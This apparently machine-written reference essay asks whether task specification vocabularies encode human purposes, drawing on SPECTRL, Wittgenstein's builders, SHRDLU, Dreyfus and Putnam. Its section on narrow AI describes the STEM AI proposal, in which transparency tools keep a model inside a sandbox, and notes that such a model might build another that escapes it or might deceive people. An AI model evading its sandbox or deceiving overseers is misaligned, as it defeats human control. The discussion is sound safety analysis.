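# Human purposes in the vocabulary of task specification languages

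## What task languages are and what is claimed about their words

A task specification language is a fixed vocabulary and grammar in which people state tasks to a machine. Engineers have built such languages for robots, planning programs and systems that learn from rewards, and even a form with a few blanks counts as a very small one. Some AI safety researchers want very capable systems that know little about human beings. People would still have to tell those systems what to do, and the vocabulary they use might give the systems some of the knowledge that the designers tried to keep out.

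One template will serve as the example throughout:

> Find a coolant that is useful at minus 40 degrees, safe, and give a complete synthesis route.

"Coolant" and "minus 40" fill slots, and a user could put "lubricant" and "200" there instead. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021), a paper on turning English commands into logical formulas, similarly defines a task specification as a task descriptor, a set of values that fill it, and an operator that turns the two into some representation. "Open the refrigerator" and "open the garage" share a descriptor and so belong to one class of tasks, while "pick up a red apple" belongs to another. The coolant and lubricant requests likewise form one class. The words "useful", "safe" and "complete" stay the same when the slots change, and most of the argument concerns words like these.

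Such words are predicates. A predicate is a word in the language that is true or false of an object or of several objects, as "cooked" is true of some potatoes and "on top of" is true of some pairs of things. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, built a language called SPECTRL in which it is easy to see how much work the predicates do. A specification in SPECTRL is a test on the full record of a robot's behaviour, and it returns true if the robot accomplished the task. The grammar has only four constructs. "Achieve *b*" requires the robot to reach, at some moment, a state in which the predicate *b* holds. "Ensuring *b*" attaches to a task the condition that *b* holds the whole time. A semicolon puts one task after another, and "or" offers a choice. Suppose someone wants a quadcopter to fly to a place *q*, take a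 photograph and come back to its owner at *p*, without hitting a building *O* or running out of power. The formula is

achieve (reach *q*; reach *p*) ensuring (avoid *O* ∧ fuel > 0)

The photograph, which was the point of the trip, does not appear in it. "Reach *x*" is a small function that comes out true when every coordinate of the robot's state lies within one unit of *x*. The coolant request, adapted to the same grammar, looks like this, with *x* for a substance and *r* for a route:

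achieve (coolant(*x*) ∧ useful(*x*, −40) ∧ safe(*x*)); achieve complete(*r*, *x*)

SPECTRL's grammar supplies the "and" and the "then". For everything else, the user can define a new predicate as any function from states to true or false, so someone still has to write the function for "safe". Other designs also leave such words to predicates. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) requires a formal task language to be defined over predicates. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017), Littman, Topcu and colleagues want a specification to work like a program that runs unchanged in any environment. That is a reasonable hope for operators such as "eventually" and "always", but it is harder to achieve for "safe".

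The language also needs an ontology, a list of the kinds, properties and relations assumed to exist. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a taxonomy of the uses of language in robots and similar agents, describes a system called ViLaIn. Given an instruction and an observed scene, ViLaIn writes a list of objects, an initial state and a goal in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. Anything missing from the list of objects cannot appear in the goal. The coolant template's ontology includes substances, temperatures and synthesis routes but no people, although a substance presumably has to be safe for someone.

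A specification can also be exact and still be the wrong one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification, which defines the behaviour people want, from validation, which checks that the definition meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. If a programmer defines "safe" as "does not burn", a machine can apply that definition without error and will classify sulphur dioxide as safe, because it does not burn, even though it is poisonous to breathe.

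### Systems meant to know little about people

A domain-restricted AI is a system meant to be capable in one field, such as chemistry, and to know little about anything else. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. It describes AlphaFold as highly intelligent within its domain but easy to control because it lacks autonomy and generality. Some people want narrow systems only for their reliability. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model trained only on validated physics simulations will make fewer confident errors on unfamiliar problems, and that its inability to handle anything else is an advantage. This argument does not depend on which subjects are excluded.

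The argument that matters for task languages concerns one excluded subject, human models. A human model is information inside a system that lets it predict what people think, want or do. Kumar and Garrabrant's 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of a highly accurate machine-learning model of whether people would say yes or no to descriptions of outcomes. They distinguish this approval from what people would want on reflection, because people sometimes approve of things that are bad for them.

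People who favor building AI without human models argue mainly that a machine that cannot predict people will find it harder to deceive them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a plan based on this argument, called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which inspect the inside of a network, to make sure that it considers nothing outside that sandbox. The model might solve problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology, with economic gains that could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. Hubinger warns that this version of the plan is his own and that proponents might not endorse it. He thinks that the best possible STEM AI would probably still have instrumental goals that conflict with human ones, so the plan depends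 on training that stops such goals from arising in practice. A model that stays in its sandbox could also create another model that does not. And a STEM AI could not help to align its successors, because that work requires thinking about people.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes a closely related idea in its entry *Behaviorist genie*. A behaviorist genie is an AI whose builders prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. According to the entry, this design might need a reliable way to detect every time the AI models a human, or anything that humans have partly affected. Vocabularies fall into this second category. A commenter on the page doubts that people would ever accept such a large loss of usefulness, or that the restriction makes the control problem much easier.

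### What a task gives away

Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical research on safe systems without human models, and they explained why it would be hard. One difficulty is making such systems useful. Someone has to turn a useful task into a well-specified one that is independent of humans, either by hand or with systems that do not model humans themselves. Their examples of tasks in that form are theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing. Under the heading "Implicit Human Models", they question whether the independence is ever complete. They write that even tasks that seem independent "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations".

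They give two examples. A mass transit system is for people to ride in, so it is hard to see how anyone could specify the design problem without modelling humans. Even a set of puzzles, which seems much less tied to humans, contains information about its designers, and it contains more if they tuned the puzzles to encode problems that people care about.

The passage claims only "a little", gives no measure, and is about tasks rather than the words people use to state them. A task can reveal something about people's interests that its wording doesn't mention. For example, a mathematician who asks a theorem prover about prime numbers rather than a random string of symbols reveals something about what interests mathematicians, even though the logic she uses to state the question has no word for interest.

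Kumar and Garrabrant cite *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, by Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), for the idea that things that do not describe humans can still contain information about human preferences. A robot usually begins work in a place where people have already been acting, so the state of the place reflects what they want. From that initial state alone, the paper's algorithm inferred which side effects the robot should avoid and how people preferred things to be organised. People also arrange vocabularies for their own ends, so the result lends the passage some support. However, Shah and colleagues ran the algorithm only in small environments built to show its properties, and never on a vocabulary. The method is also a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from the traces of its actions, so it assumes from the start that somebody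 was there and wanted something. A chemistry system with no notion of people might have the same evidence and not reach that conclusion.

### Three claims

People who say that task words are "about us" may mean any of three things. The division below is this reference's own.

- **The origin claim:** people chose the vocabulary for their own purposes.
- **The meaning claim:** some of the words cannot be correctly defined without mentioning human purposes.
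- **The information claim:** a system that applies the words correctly must hold information about human interests.

The origin claim is hard to deny for the coolant template, because "coolant" groups brine, ammonia and silicone oil, which have little in common apart from what people do with them. But the origin claim can be true of a word when the meaning claim is false, as with "minus 40 degrees". Suppose an engineer chose that figure because her trucks have to start on the coldest night of the year. Her need for the trucks to start explains why the figure is in the request, but it isn't part of what the figure means. "Minus 40 degrees" means 233.15 kelvin, which a machine with a thermometer can check.

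The meaning claim can be true while the information claim is false. Even if we assume for now that every correct definition of "safe" must include harm to people (the word is examined later, along with "useful" and "complete"), a machine could apply the word without containing the knowledge of what harms people. It could send every candidate substance to a toxicology laboratory, receive a yes or a no, and keep no record of the answers. It would apply "safe" exactly as well as the laboratory does, but the knowledge would be in the laboratory, and the machine would store little more than the laboratory's address.

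That machine would be slow, because a search through millions of molecules would require millions of laboratory reports. A practical system would instead learn to predict the verdicts, and to predict them well it would need information about what harms people. A printed list of approved substances is an intermediate case. It never mentions people, but a clever reader who noticed that it left out everything corrosive could begin to infer that people have skin.

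The information claim can also hold where the meaning claim fails. For example, "safe" could be replaced with a list of physical limits, such as a flash point above one figure and a vapour pressure below another. The definitions of these limits do not mention people, but someone chose the figures to suit human lungs, and the machine now contains those figures. A purely physical vocabulary can therefore still contain information about people.

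How much information counts? Kumar and Garrabrant speak of the mutual information between a system's knowledge and human preferences, and the standard measure is

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ in bits, and $H(X \mid Y)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $Y$ is known. Suppose an outsider has eight equally likely guesses about what the customers are afraid of, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If reading the vocabulary always narrows these to two equally likely guesses, 1 bit remains, so the vocabulary reveals 2 bits. The measure is zero only when $X$ and $Y$ are independent, so almost any vocabulary of human origin will reveal some fraction of a bit. The information claim is therefore close to trivial unless someone specifies how much the vocabulary reveals and about what.

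### The thesis at full strength

In its strongest form, the thesis is that every language able to state worthwhile tasks contains a compressed picture of human interests. A "picture" here means much more than 2 bits of information. A reader who knew the coolant vocabulary but nothing else about people should be able to infer a fair amount about them, for instance that some substances injure them and that half a recipe is no use to them. "Every" means that even a cleverly designed language could not avoid this. The origin claim alone is not enough to support this thesis, since purposes can explain a word without leaving a trace in it.

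A single language would refute the thesis if people could use it to state tasks worth doing and a machine could apply its words correctly, but it left an outsider hardly better than chance at predicting what people want. Theorem proving is an obvious place to look for one, because a program can check a proof without consulting anyone. Showing that any observer, human or not, would arrive at the same concepts would also refute the thesis, because the words would then carry information about the world and very little about us.

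A fair test of the thesis counts the information in a language's vocabulary together with the information in the sentences written in it. A general-purpose programming language has no word for harm or for use, and it can state any task that a computer can check, so it refutes the thesis on a literal reading. But anyone who wanted the coolant would have to write out a definition of "safe" in it, and the sentence would then contain the information that the vocabulary lacks. The outsider in the test must also receive the language without the label "worthwhile". If that word just means "wanted by people", then anyone who learns that a task is worthwhile learns something about people by definition, which would favor the thesis unfairly.

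Some work bears on whether a counterexample could exist: thought experiments about very small languages, arguments about what fixes the meaning of a word, attempts at definition, and some mathematical results. Other work bears on how close existing vocabularies come to being one: inspection of the languages now in use, histories of engineered ontologies and of everyday menus and forms, and experiments on people and neural networks.

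## Thought experiments about very small languages

Near the start of his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a task language whose four words are "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder, A, calls out the building stones in the order he needs them, and an assistant, B, brings the kind of stone he has learnt to bring at each call. Wittgenstein tells the reader to "conceive this as a complete primitive language". If a language this small can be complete, it is a good place to look for a vocabulary that reveals almost nothing about people.

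Wittgenstein wanted a language for which Augustine's account of learning to speak, in which words are names for objects, would be correct. Even in this language, the names depend on the work. The assistant, B, learns "slab" by learning to fetch slabs, and the builder, A, needs a separate word for slabs because a beam will not do in their place. The language has no words for colours because nothing in the job depends on colour. In section 8, colour, number and place matter, and Wittgenstein adds colour samples, letters that serve as numerals, and the words "this" and "there", used with a pointing gesture. A can now call "d–slab–there" while holding up a sample, and B brings four slabs of that colour to the spot. Harris, in *Wittgenstein on 'Primitive' Languages*, observes that the builder's calls serve a specific end, and argues that they would not be linguistic signs if it made no difference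 which stone B fetched. The origin claim is therefore true of this language almost by construction.

The article *Philosophical Investigations 2*, a commentary on the passage, suggests that such a language is complete when its words are sufficient tools for the activity in which people use them. A and B may still fail sometimes, but never because they lack a word. By that standard, the quadcopter predicates in the previous section were incomplete, because they could not express the request for the photograph. Whether four words are enough depends on the activity, so nobody can apply the standard without naming one.

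### Rhees's objection

In section 6 Wittgenstein adds that the four words could be the whole language of a tribe. Rush Rhees, a former student of his, objected in "Wittgenstein's Builders" (1960) to the idea of people who speak only on the job, not to the small vocabulary. His argument is roughly as follows (the mason and the starting pistol are not his examples).

1. People use a word such as "slab" in many connections. A mason who shouts it at work can also complain at dinner about the price of slabs.
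2. The tribe has no such other uses. B reacts to "Slab!" as a runner reacts to a starting pistol, so the call is only a signal in a game that the two of them play.
3. In a game of signals, B can react correctly or incorrectly. But nobody can say something that turns out to make no sense, because any sound outside the four simply isn't a signal.
4. People learn the difference between sense and nonsense by talking about many things, in a life where what they say in one place bears on what they say in another. The tribe has no life of that kind, so it has no language.

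*Rhees's builders* (2014), a post on the blog Language Goes on Holiday about the dispute, compares this remark with others by Wittgenstein. In section 19 he writes that to imagine a language is to imagine a form of life, and in section 25 that telling stories and chatting are as much a part of our natural history as walking and eating. The builders do neither, and they seem hardly human. Harris adds the more practical doubts that a tribe would need cooks, farmers and weavers, who would have no use for the four words, and that a community in which only the builders ever spoke would be odd.

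If Rhees is right, his argument bears on the three claims but shows little about "safe" in particular, because it applies equally to every word. "Minus 40 degrees" depends on a shared life as much as "safe" does. The argument supports the view that words mean something only because people live with them, but a definition of "slab" could be correct without mentioning people. *Language and Conversation* (1990), which takes up Rhees's paper, ties language to "the culture and histories of peoples" and stresses that these differ within one species. On that view, a vocabulary might reveal more about the Romans or the Victorians than about human beings in general.

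### Replies to Rhees

Wittgenstein had anticipated the related complaint that the builders' language is incomplete because it consists only of orders. In section 18 he replies by asking whether our own language is complete, and whether it was complete before people added the symbols of chemistry and the notation of the calculus. He compares our language to an old city that keeps adding suburbs. If no language is ever complete in the critic's sense, incompleteness is no more a defect in the builders' language than in English.

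Harris calls this reply half-hearted. He argues that chemical symbols are extra vocabulary, whereas the builders have no way to distinguish an order from a statement or a question, so he denies that their calls are orders. He is right that the cases differ. Section 18 answers the objection that the language has too few parts, but Rhees's objection was not about the number of parts.

Readers give a better reply in the comments under the blog post. One suggests that a form of life need not be a whole life. Musical notation is a small language tied to one activity, and musicians also do other things. Another reader points out that in an earlier version of the passage the builder is Wittgenstein himself, who agrees on a few words with a helper before they start. Such an arrangement is easy to imagine, and task specification languages work the same way. The engineer who writes a formula for a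 quadcopter also talks about other things, so Rhees's objection doesn't apply to her.

Rhees's objection may still apply to the quadcopter, which has no conversations outside its work, so the task language could be the only language it has. Rhees would presumably say that the quadcopter only receives signals. Even if that is true, the quadcopter could still fly to the right place, which is all the information claim requires.

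Rabern (2018), in *A formal semantics for Wittgenstein's builder language*, shows how much a theory of meaning can state without mentioning the builders' life. His unfinished draft covers the larger language of section 8. He supposes that each call contains a silent verb, "put", and he gives every word a mathematical object as its meaning. "Slab" stands for a function that is true of *x* when *x* is a slab. The letter "b" requires that two sets have exactly two members in common. So when A calls "b–slab–there", holds up a red sample and points, the result is

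$$\#\big(\{x : x \text{ is red and } x \text{ is a slab}\} \cap \{y : \text{the assistant puts } y \text{ there}\}\big) = 2$$

The formula is true if the assistant puts exactly two red slabs at the spot. It does not yet make the call an order. Rabern leaves that task to others, but suggests that an imperative adds an item to the hearer's to-do list. He also says that he draws no sweeping conclusions, which is wise, because his entry for "slab" uses the English word "slab" on its right-hand side. Readers understand the entry because they already know what slabs are. The entry does not explain what gives the word its meaning, which semantic externalists say depends partly on things outside the speaker's head.

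A machine would need something other than the English word, so a programmer could define a slab as a flat stone less than a fifth as thick as it is wide. This definition mentions no people, so the meaning claim fails for "slab". Now suppose some stones in the yard have cracks, and A adds a fifth word, "sound". B brings stones, A sends some back, and B gradually learns which ones to leave in the pile. A stone sound enough for a garden bench may not be sound enough for a bridge, so to apply "sound" B must find out something about what A is building and how much weight it has to carry.

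The four original words are a doubtful counterexample to the thesis, because A does all the planning. The words do seem to state tasks worth doing, and an outsider who read their definitions would learn little about what people want. But A knows what the building is for, and he breaks the work into errands so small that four words can state them. Four words would not be enough if he wanted to ask for a house in one sentence. A vocabulary can apparently contain very little information about people as long as a person stands next to the machine and supplies the rest, one call at a time.

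A thought experiment can in principle refute the thesis by supplying a single counterexample. It can't measure how many bits a vocabulary reveals, and it depends on what the reader is willing to count as imagining. Language Goes on Holiday argues that someone who insists on filling in the builders' lives, or that there is no language without such lives, discovers only what he is prepared to call a language. A working program leaves less room for such judgments, because anyone can type a sentence and see what happens.

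### SHRDLU and its blocks

Around 1970 Terry Winograd, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote SHRDLU, a program that did the assistant's job. It simulated a robot arm above a table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and it accepted typed English. Ben-Avi's course notes, *Shrdlu*, describe it as three programs that could call on one another at any point. One parsed the grammar, one checked whether phrases made sense, and one proved facts about the blocks.

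The command "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two readings. Either the pyramid is on the block and should go into the box, or the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU's grammar program first reads "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single phrase. The rule for "on" then calls the deductive program to check whether the blue pyramid is currently on the block. The parser keeps this reading if it is; otherwise, it goes back, attaches "on the block" to the verb, and checks that exactly one block is in the box. SHRDLU could settle such questions because its world was closed: its data implied every truth it needed, so it could treat anything it couldn't prove as false.

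Most of the words in this world concern shape, size, colour and position, so they resemble "slab" rather than "sound", but "own" is an exception. In the sample dialogue the user types that the blue pyramid is hers, and then that she owns the blocks that are not red but nothing that supports a pyramid. SHRDLU stores this as data and new theorems. When she asks whether she owns the box, it answers no. Dreyfus (1992), in a critique first published in 1979, quotes the objection of Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, that SHRDLU tests ownership only by checking whether an object carries the tag "owned". Simon would have credited it with understanding if it could recall how it came by a box, check for a receipt, or respond differently when asked to move its own box and when asked to move someone else's.

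SHRDLU is a real example of the machine that sends its samples to a toxicology laboratory, except that it relied on its user's judgments instead of a laboratory's. "Own" is hard to define without mentioning people, but SHRDLU could answer questions about ownership correctly with almost no information about people, as long as what the user had told it covered the case.

The philosopher John Haugeland pressed the point in 1985 with an imaginary conversation, which The Universe of Discourse's *John Haugeland on the failure of micro-worlds* (2026) reproduces. A user offers SHRDLU a squirt gun for a big red block. SHRDLU's vocabulary lacks "trade", so the user defines a trade as a free exchange of property. It also lacks "free", whose definition uses "act", whose definition uses "people", which is missing too. The example supports the meaning claim less strongly than it seems to, because Haugeland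 chose definitions that each lead to another human word. A programmer could have defined a trade as a swap of two "owned" tags, and SHRDLU could probably have stored that, but it still couldn't have told a good trade from a bad one. Haugeland's own example of what was missing is that a second squirt gun is worth less than the first.

### Dreyfus on micro-worlds

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led the laboratory's work, called a simplified domain like SHRDLU's a "micro-world". They admitted in 1970 that almost every statement about such a domain would be false of the real world, but they hoped to build many of them and draw general understanding from the collection. In one candidate, bargaining, a girl called Janet offers her lollipop for another child's ball. Minsky and Papert listed what a machine would need to follow the offer, and wrote that the list seems endless but is "only large".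 It includes time, people, persuading, stealing, owning, and how to compare the value of foods with that of toys.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that this hope came from physics, where a researcher can study a small isolated system and then add to it because the same laws hold in small and large systems. He argued that human affairs cannot be divided this way, because a world in the ordinary sense is "an organized body of objects, purposes, skills, and practices". The worlds of business and theatre are "local elaborations of a whole which they presuppose", and someone who knew nothing of that whole could not make sense of a box office. In his view, "there is no such thing as a blocks world", only a set of facts about blocks, and adding more sets of facts will never produce the children's world that blocks belong to.

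What happened at MIT fits this account. In a later proposal, the laboratory conceded that extending SHRDLU's abilities to larger worlds had not been straightforward, and Winograd later called the programs of the period "brittle". But a few years' work with the methods of the 1970s would probably also have failed if the list were merely very large.

Dreyfus's discussion of arches comes closer to task words. Patrick Winston's 1970 program learned from examples that an arch is a block lying on two upright blocks that do not touch. People also know an arch as something they can walk through, and Winston proposed adding this as a predicate. Dreyfus replied that the predicate relies on what people know about walking simply because they have bodies. He argued that progress would have to wait until someone wrote that knowledge down or computers had human bodies and appetites.

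An engineer would probably specify an opening at least two metres high and eighty centimetres wide instead. The machine can check this with a ruler, without any concept of walking. So for many doorways the predicate does not require a body, and the meaning claim is weaker than Dreyfus supposed. The figures still indicate roughly how big the users are, which is a small instance of the information claim. But an archway with a ten-metre drop behind it could also meet the specification, and no one would call that something to walk through.

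Dreyfus also conceded more to narrow systems than his reputation suggests. He praised DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry data, and said that it succeeded because it was restricted to a narrow domain of facts. He denied only that such programs were steps towards general intelligence. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, which he wrote with his brother Stuart, grants that abstract laws can describe the domain of theoretical physics without mentioning the background skills that physics requires, even though those skills may resist formalisation. Both concessions count against the thesis that every worthwhile task language pictures human interests. Working out a molecule's structure from its spectrum is a worthwhile task, and atoms, bonds and masses seem to be enough to state it. The coolant request is harder to classify, because it adds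 "useful" and "safe" to the chemistry.

### Why a label does not capture usefulness

Suppose someone wanted to add usefulness to SHRDLU's world by giving each object a score. Dreyfus had an argument against this too, which starts from a result by Satosi Watanabe, a researcher in pattern recognition. Every pair of objects has the same number of predicates in common. If every possible grouping of *n* objects counts as a predicate, there are $2^n$ groupings, and each pair of objects belongs together to $2^{n-2}$ of them. With four stones there are 16 groupings, and two slabs share four of them, as do a slab and a beam. Two slabs look more alike than a slab and a beam only to someone who gives some groupings more weight than others. Watanabe concluded that the choice of weights depends on a system of values, and that people have values where machines have only objectives. The counting is correct,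 but it doesn't show that the weights must come from human values, because stones of similar shape also stack in similar ways for any builder.

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, thought that Watanabe had conceded too much by speaking of values at all, because the word makes a value sound like "one more property that can be added to or subtracted from an object", like hardness or colour. Dreyfus followed Martin Heidegger's account of how people use tools. A carpenter at work picks up a hammer with a skill that she may never have put into words, in a workshop where nails, boards, customers and her own trade already give it a place. She does not first perceive the hammer and then notice that it is useful. Her concerns determine what she notices, and are not themselves objects in the room. A score attached to the hammer records a result of her skill, concerns and surroundings, but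 omits them.

The predicate useful(*x*, −40) in the coolant request is such a label. Suppose an engineer receives a fluid that satisfies it but makes the rubber hoses in her trucks swell. She adds a slot for hoses. Then the fluid corrodes an aluminium radiator, and she adds another slot. Dreyfus would expect her to keep adding slots, because each one is relevant only through her need for the trucks to run, and that need is not in the list. He also held that people often discover what they needed only when they get it, so she may not know she wants an odourless coolant until she smells one.

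This is a good argument against a fixed label with one or two slots. It is less convincing against a longer list or a function that takes the whole situation as input. For a fleet of identical trucks, the list might well end after ten entries. Dreyfus himself says that human concerns need to be only as specific as the situation demands, and the same can hold for a specification.

### Language models and where their knowledge comes from

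In 1972 Dreyfus wrote that "further significant progress in Cognitive Simulation or in Artificial Intelligence is extremely unlikely". Papert had already written *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a long attack on the philosopher's earlier work. In it he accused Dreyfus of believing that no algorithm could do a task because he couldn't imagine how one could. Papert was right on this point. Language models, neural networks that learn to continue human text, now handle "trade", "own" and "useful" in ordinary conversation, and they run on the digital computers that Dreyfus thought could not do this.

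The Universe of Discourse describes a conversation in which Claude, a model built by Anthropic, was asked to pretend that it had a blocks world like SHRDLU's and then received Haugeland's offer of a squirt gun for a big red block. Claude answered that it had no real way to accept a squirt gun but could add a red block to the table. After a proposal to designate the squirt gun as its property, Claude agreed to the deal and joked that it might use the gun to threaten uncooperative pyramids. One playful conversation isn't a test, but Claude's replies went well beyond what Haugeland had asked for. The Universe of Discourse concludes that Claude contains a model of trading and property, "or at least of how we talk about such things".

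That qualification is compatible with the other half of Dreyfus's argument, that everyday words rest on bodies, needs and shared practices, and that nobody would manage to write all this down as facts and rules. Nobody did, and the models learned instead from text by people who have bodies, own things and make trades, so their knowledge comes from the source he named. His mistake over the arch was to think that a machine must either be given an explicit description of walking or have legs. It could also learn from the enormous amount of text that people who walk have written about other things. The brothers' article had come closer to this possibility when it called neural networks "a live option" again, in contrast to programs built from symbols and rules.

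Success by this route does not prove that it is the only one. A system that had never seen human text might learn to apply "sound" by experimenting to find which stones hold up a bridge. But if someone wants a chemistry system to know little about people, using a language model to interpret the words of the coolant request puts back much of the knowledge they meant to leave out.

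## Whether the meaning of a task word depends on the people who use it

Semantic externalists think that when an engineer types "valve" or "safe" into a task template, the word's meaning depends partly on the substances around her and the people she talks to. In their view, her own idea of a valve isn't enough to determine which objects the word "valve" is true of. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer, quoted in the New Statesman (2025), exaggerates only slightly when she says "We're all externalists now". If externalism is right, a task word could depend on people for its meaning even in a machine that knows almost nothing about them.

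### Putnam's Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). The argument relies on a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of.

1. On the traditional theory, to know what a word means is to be in a certain psychological state, and the meaning settles the extension.
2. So if two speakers are in the same psychological state, their words must have the same extension.
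3. Imagine a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes is not H₂O but a compound with a long formula, XYZ for short. It tastes like water, and people there call it "water".
4. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue.
5. Oscar's word "water" is nevertheless true of H₂O, and his double's word is true of XYZ.
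6. So a speaker's psychological state does not settle the extension, and the traditional theory is false.

Most of the dispute is about step 5. Putnam defends it by describing how people teach such words. Someone points to a glass, says "this is water", and means that the word covers whatever is the same liquid as most of what her neighbours call water. Finding out whether another sample is the same liquid may take a century of research, but the answer was already true in 1750. One can object that the doubles are not exact copies, since human bodies are mostly water, but Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem.

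In one of Putnam's examples, the pots on Twin Earth are made of molybdenum, which people there call "aluminum". A metallurgist could easily tell it from aluminum, but an ordinary cook could not. Putnam also admits that he cannot tell an elm from a beech. He thinks of each only as a common deciduous tree, yet his word "elm" applies only to elms because he relies on other people who can tell the trees apart. He calls this the division of linguistic labour. For example, some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few test whether the gold is real, but only the testers need to know how to do the test. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, rather than a hammer, which one person can use.

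### Burge's arthritis case

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) argued that social convention can determine what a word means, just as hidden chemistry can, and that it affects thoughts as well as words.

1. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis and one false belief, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he accepts the correction.
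2. Suppose that his body, his sensations and the words he heard and spoke had all been the same up to that visit, but that doctors and dictionaries in his community had used "arthritis" for various other rheumatoid ailments too, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community the word would not mean arthritis. The patient would therefore not believe that he had arthritis in his thigh. He would believe something else.
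4. Only his social environment differs between the two cases, so what he thinks depends partly on how other people use words.

The argument applies to any word that a person only partly understands and accepts correction on. Much of the vocabulary of engineers and their customers is like this.

### What internalists say

Internalists hold that meaning depends only on what is inside the speaker. McKinsey questions whether the arthritis case really shows that the contents of a person's beliefs depend on his social and linguistic environment. An internalist can explain the case in at least two other ways. He can say that the patient has a private concept that covers thighs as well as joints, so that what he told the doctor was true, though this is awkward because the patient himself backs down. Or he can divide the content of a thought into a wide part, which the community or the surroundings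 fix, and a narrow part, which the patient shares with his double. The narrow part would explain why Oscar and his double both walk to the well when they are thirsty.

Jacquette (2016), in *Thoughts on Twin Earth*, draws a related distinction between trying to refer to something and succeeding. The two Oscars could make the same attempt but refer to different liquids, and an internalist could locate meaning in the attempt. A reviewer of Burge's essays *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects to Putnam's slogan that meanings "just ain't in the head". On this reading of Burge, the twins' thoughts differ, so meanings are in the head, but what identifies them is partly outside it.

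For task languages, dividing meaning into wide and narrow parts is the most useful of these replies, whether or not it is the right theory of meaning. Suppose two machines are exact duplicates, and their words differ in extension only because one is on Earth and the other on Twin Earth. An inspector who opened them would find the same data in both. The information claim is about those data, so a difference in meaning that comes entirely from the surroundings does not affect it. Externalists could be right about what "water" means even if internalists are right that a machine's safety depends on what is inside it.

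### Substances and evaluations

What a substance word such as "water" refers to depends mostly on the local liquid. People pick the sample, but they do not decide what it consists of. Putnam gives human interests a small role even here. He holds that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and he writes that "importance is an interest-relative notion". In one context "water" means the pure chemical, and in another it means whatever is in Lake Michigan. David Lewis thought that some properties are more natural than others regardless of what anyone cares about, which would reduce the role of interests. An engineer who wants water for a car battery needs it distilled, while a firefighter can use water with some mud in it. But a slot for purity would capture that difference, and we would learn very little about either person from it.

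Evaluative words such as "safe" combine the two kinds of dependence. In the 1920s, companies sold radium dissolved in water as a health tonic. Buyers who thought it was safe were wrong, and would have been wrong even if nobody had ever found out, because its safety depended on facts about radium and human bodies. In this respect "safe" works like "water". How much risk is too much is more like the boundary of "arthritis", which a different community could have drawn elsewhere.

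### The dispute over artefacts

Words for things that people make have caused the most disagreement. Putnam thought that "pencil", like "water", refers to whatever has the same nature as the normal local examples. He used an example from Rogers Albritton. Suppose we found nerves and organs in pencils under an electron microscope, watched the pencils spawn, and learned that there had never been any other pencils. Putnam argued that we would say pencils had turned out to be organisms, so "pencil" cannot simply mean "artefact for writing".

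Stephen Schwartz replied in 1978. *Pencils Have a Point* (Marconi 2013) recounts his argument and defends much of it. Someone who uses "pencil" to mean a thin stick that writes would apply it to the organisms too, since they are thin sticks that write. The example therefore does not show that the word lacks a descriptive meaning. Schwartz also denied that artefacts have a hidden nature comparable to DNA or molecular structure. Spoons can be made of iron or silver, for example, and people can tell what makes them all spoons without laboratory tests.

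In later work, Schwartz added a better argument. He imagined that the things we call pencils turn out to be alien spying devices, and that nobody has ever written with one. We would still want something to write with, so we would put graphite into wooden cylinders. Schwartz thought we would then say that we had real pencils at last. We would keep our description of a pencil even after discovering that the original samples did not fit it, whereas with water the sample takes priority over the description. Marconi explains the contrast by pointing out that we can make a pencil to fit the description, but if cats turned out to be robots, we could not make a real cat.

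Putnam had already allowed that people might use "pencil" as a "one-criterion" word, like "hunter", which just means one who hunts. But he thought people tend to gradually start using such words the way they use "water". I find Schwartz's case more convincing for most tools, though both sides rely mainly on what people imagine they would say.

Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, makes artefact kinds depend on the people who produce them. She first rejects the idea that function alone defines an artefact. A broken screwdriver is still a screwdriver, and a chair that its maker intends only for show is still a chair. A metal sled shaped like a wok may be able to do everything a wok can do, but it isn't one. Her own principle, for a kind *K* whose makers all share one concept of it, is roughly this:

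> Something is a *K* if and only if it is the product of a largely successful intention to make a *K*.

To have that intention, a maker needs a substantive concept of *K*s that matches any earlier makers' concept, and she must try to give the object the features it requires. "Largely" allows for failures. A cup with a gap in its base may still be a cup, though a bad one, but clay that flies off the wheel and hits the wall is not a cup.

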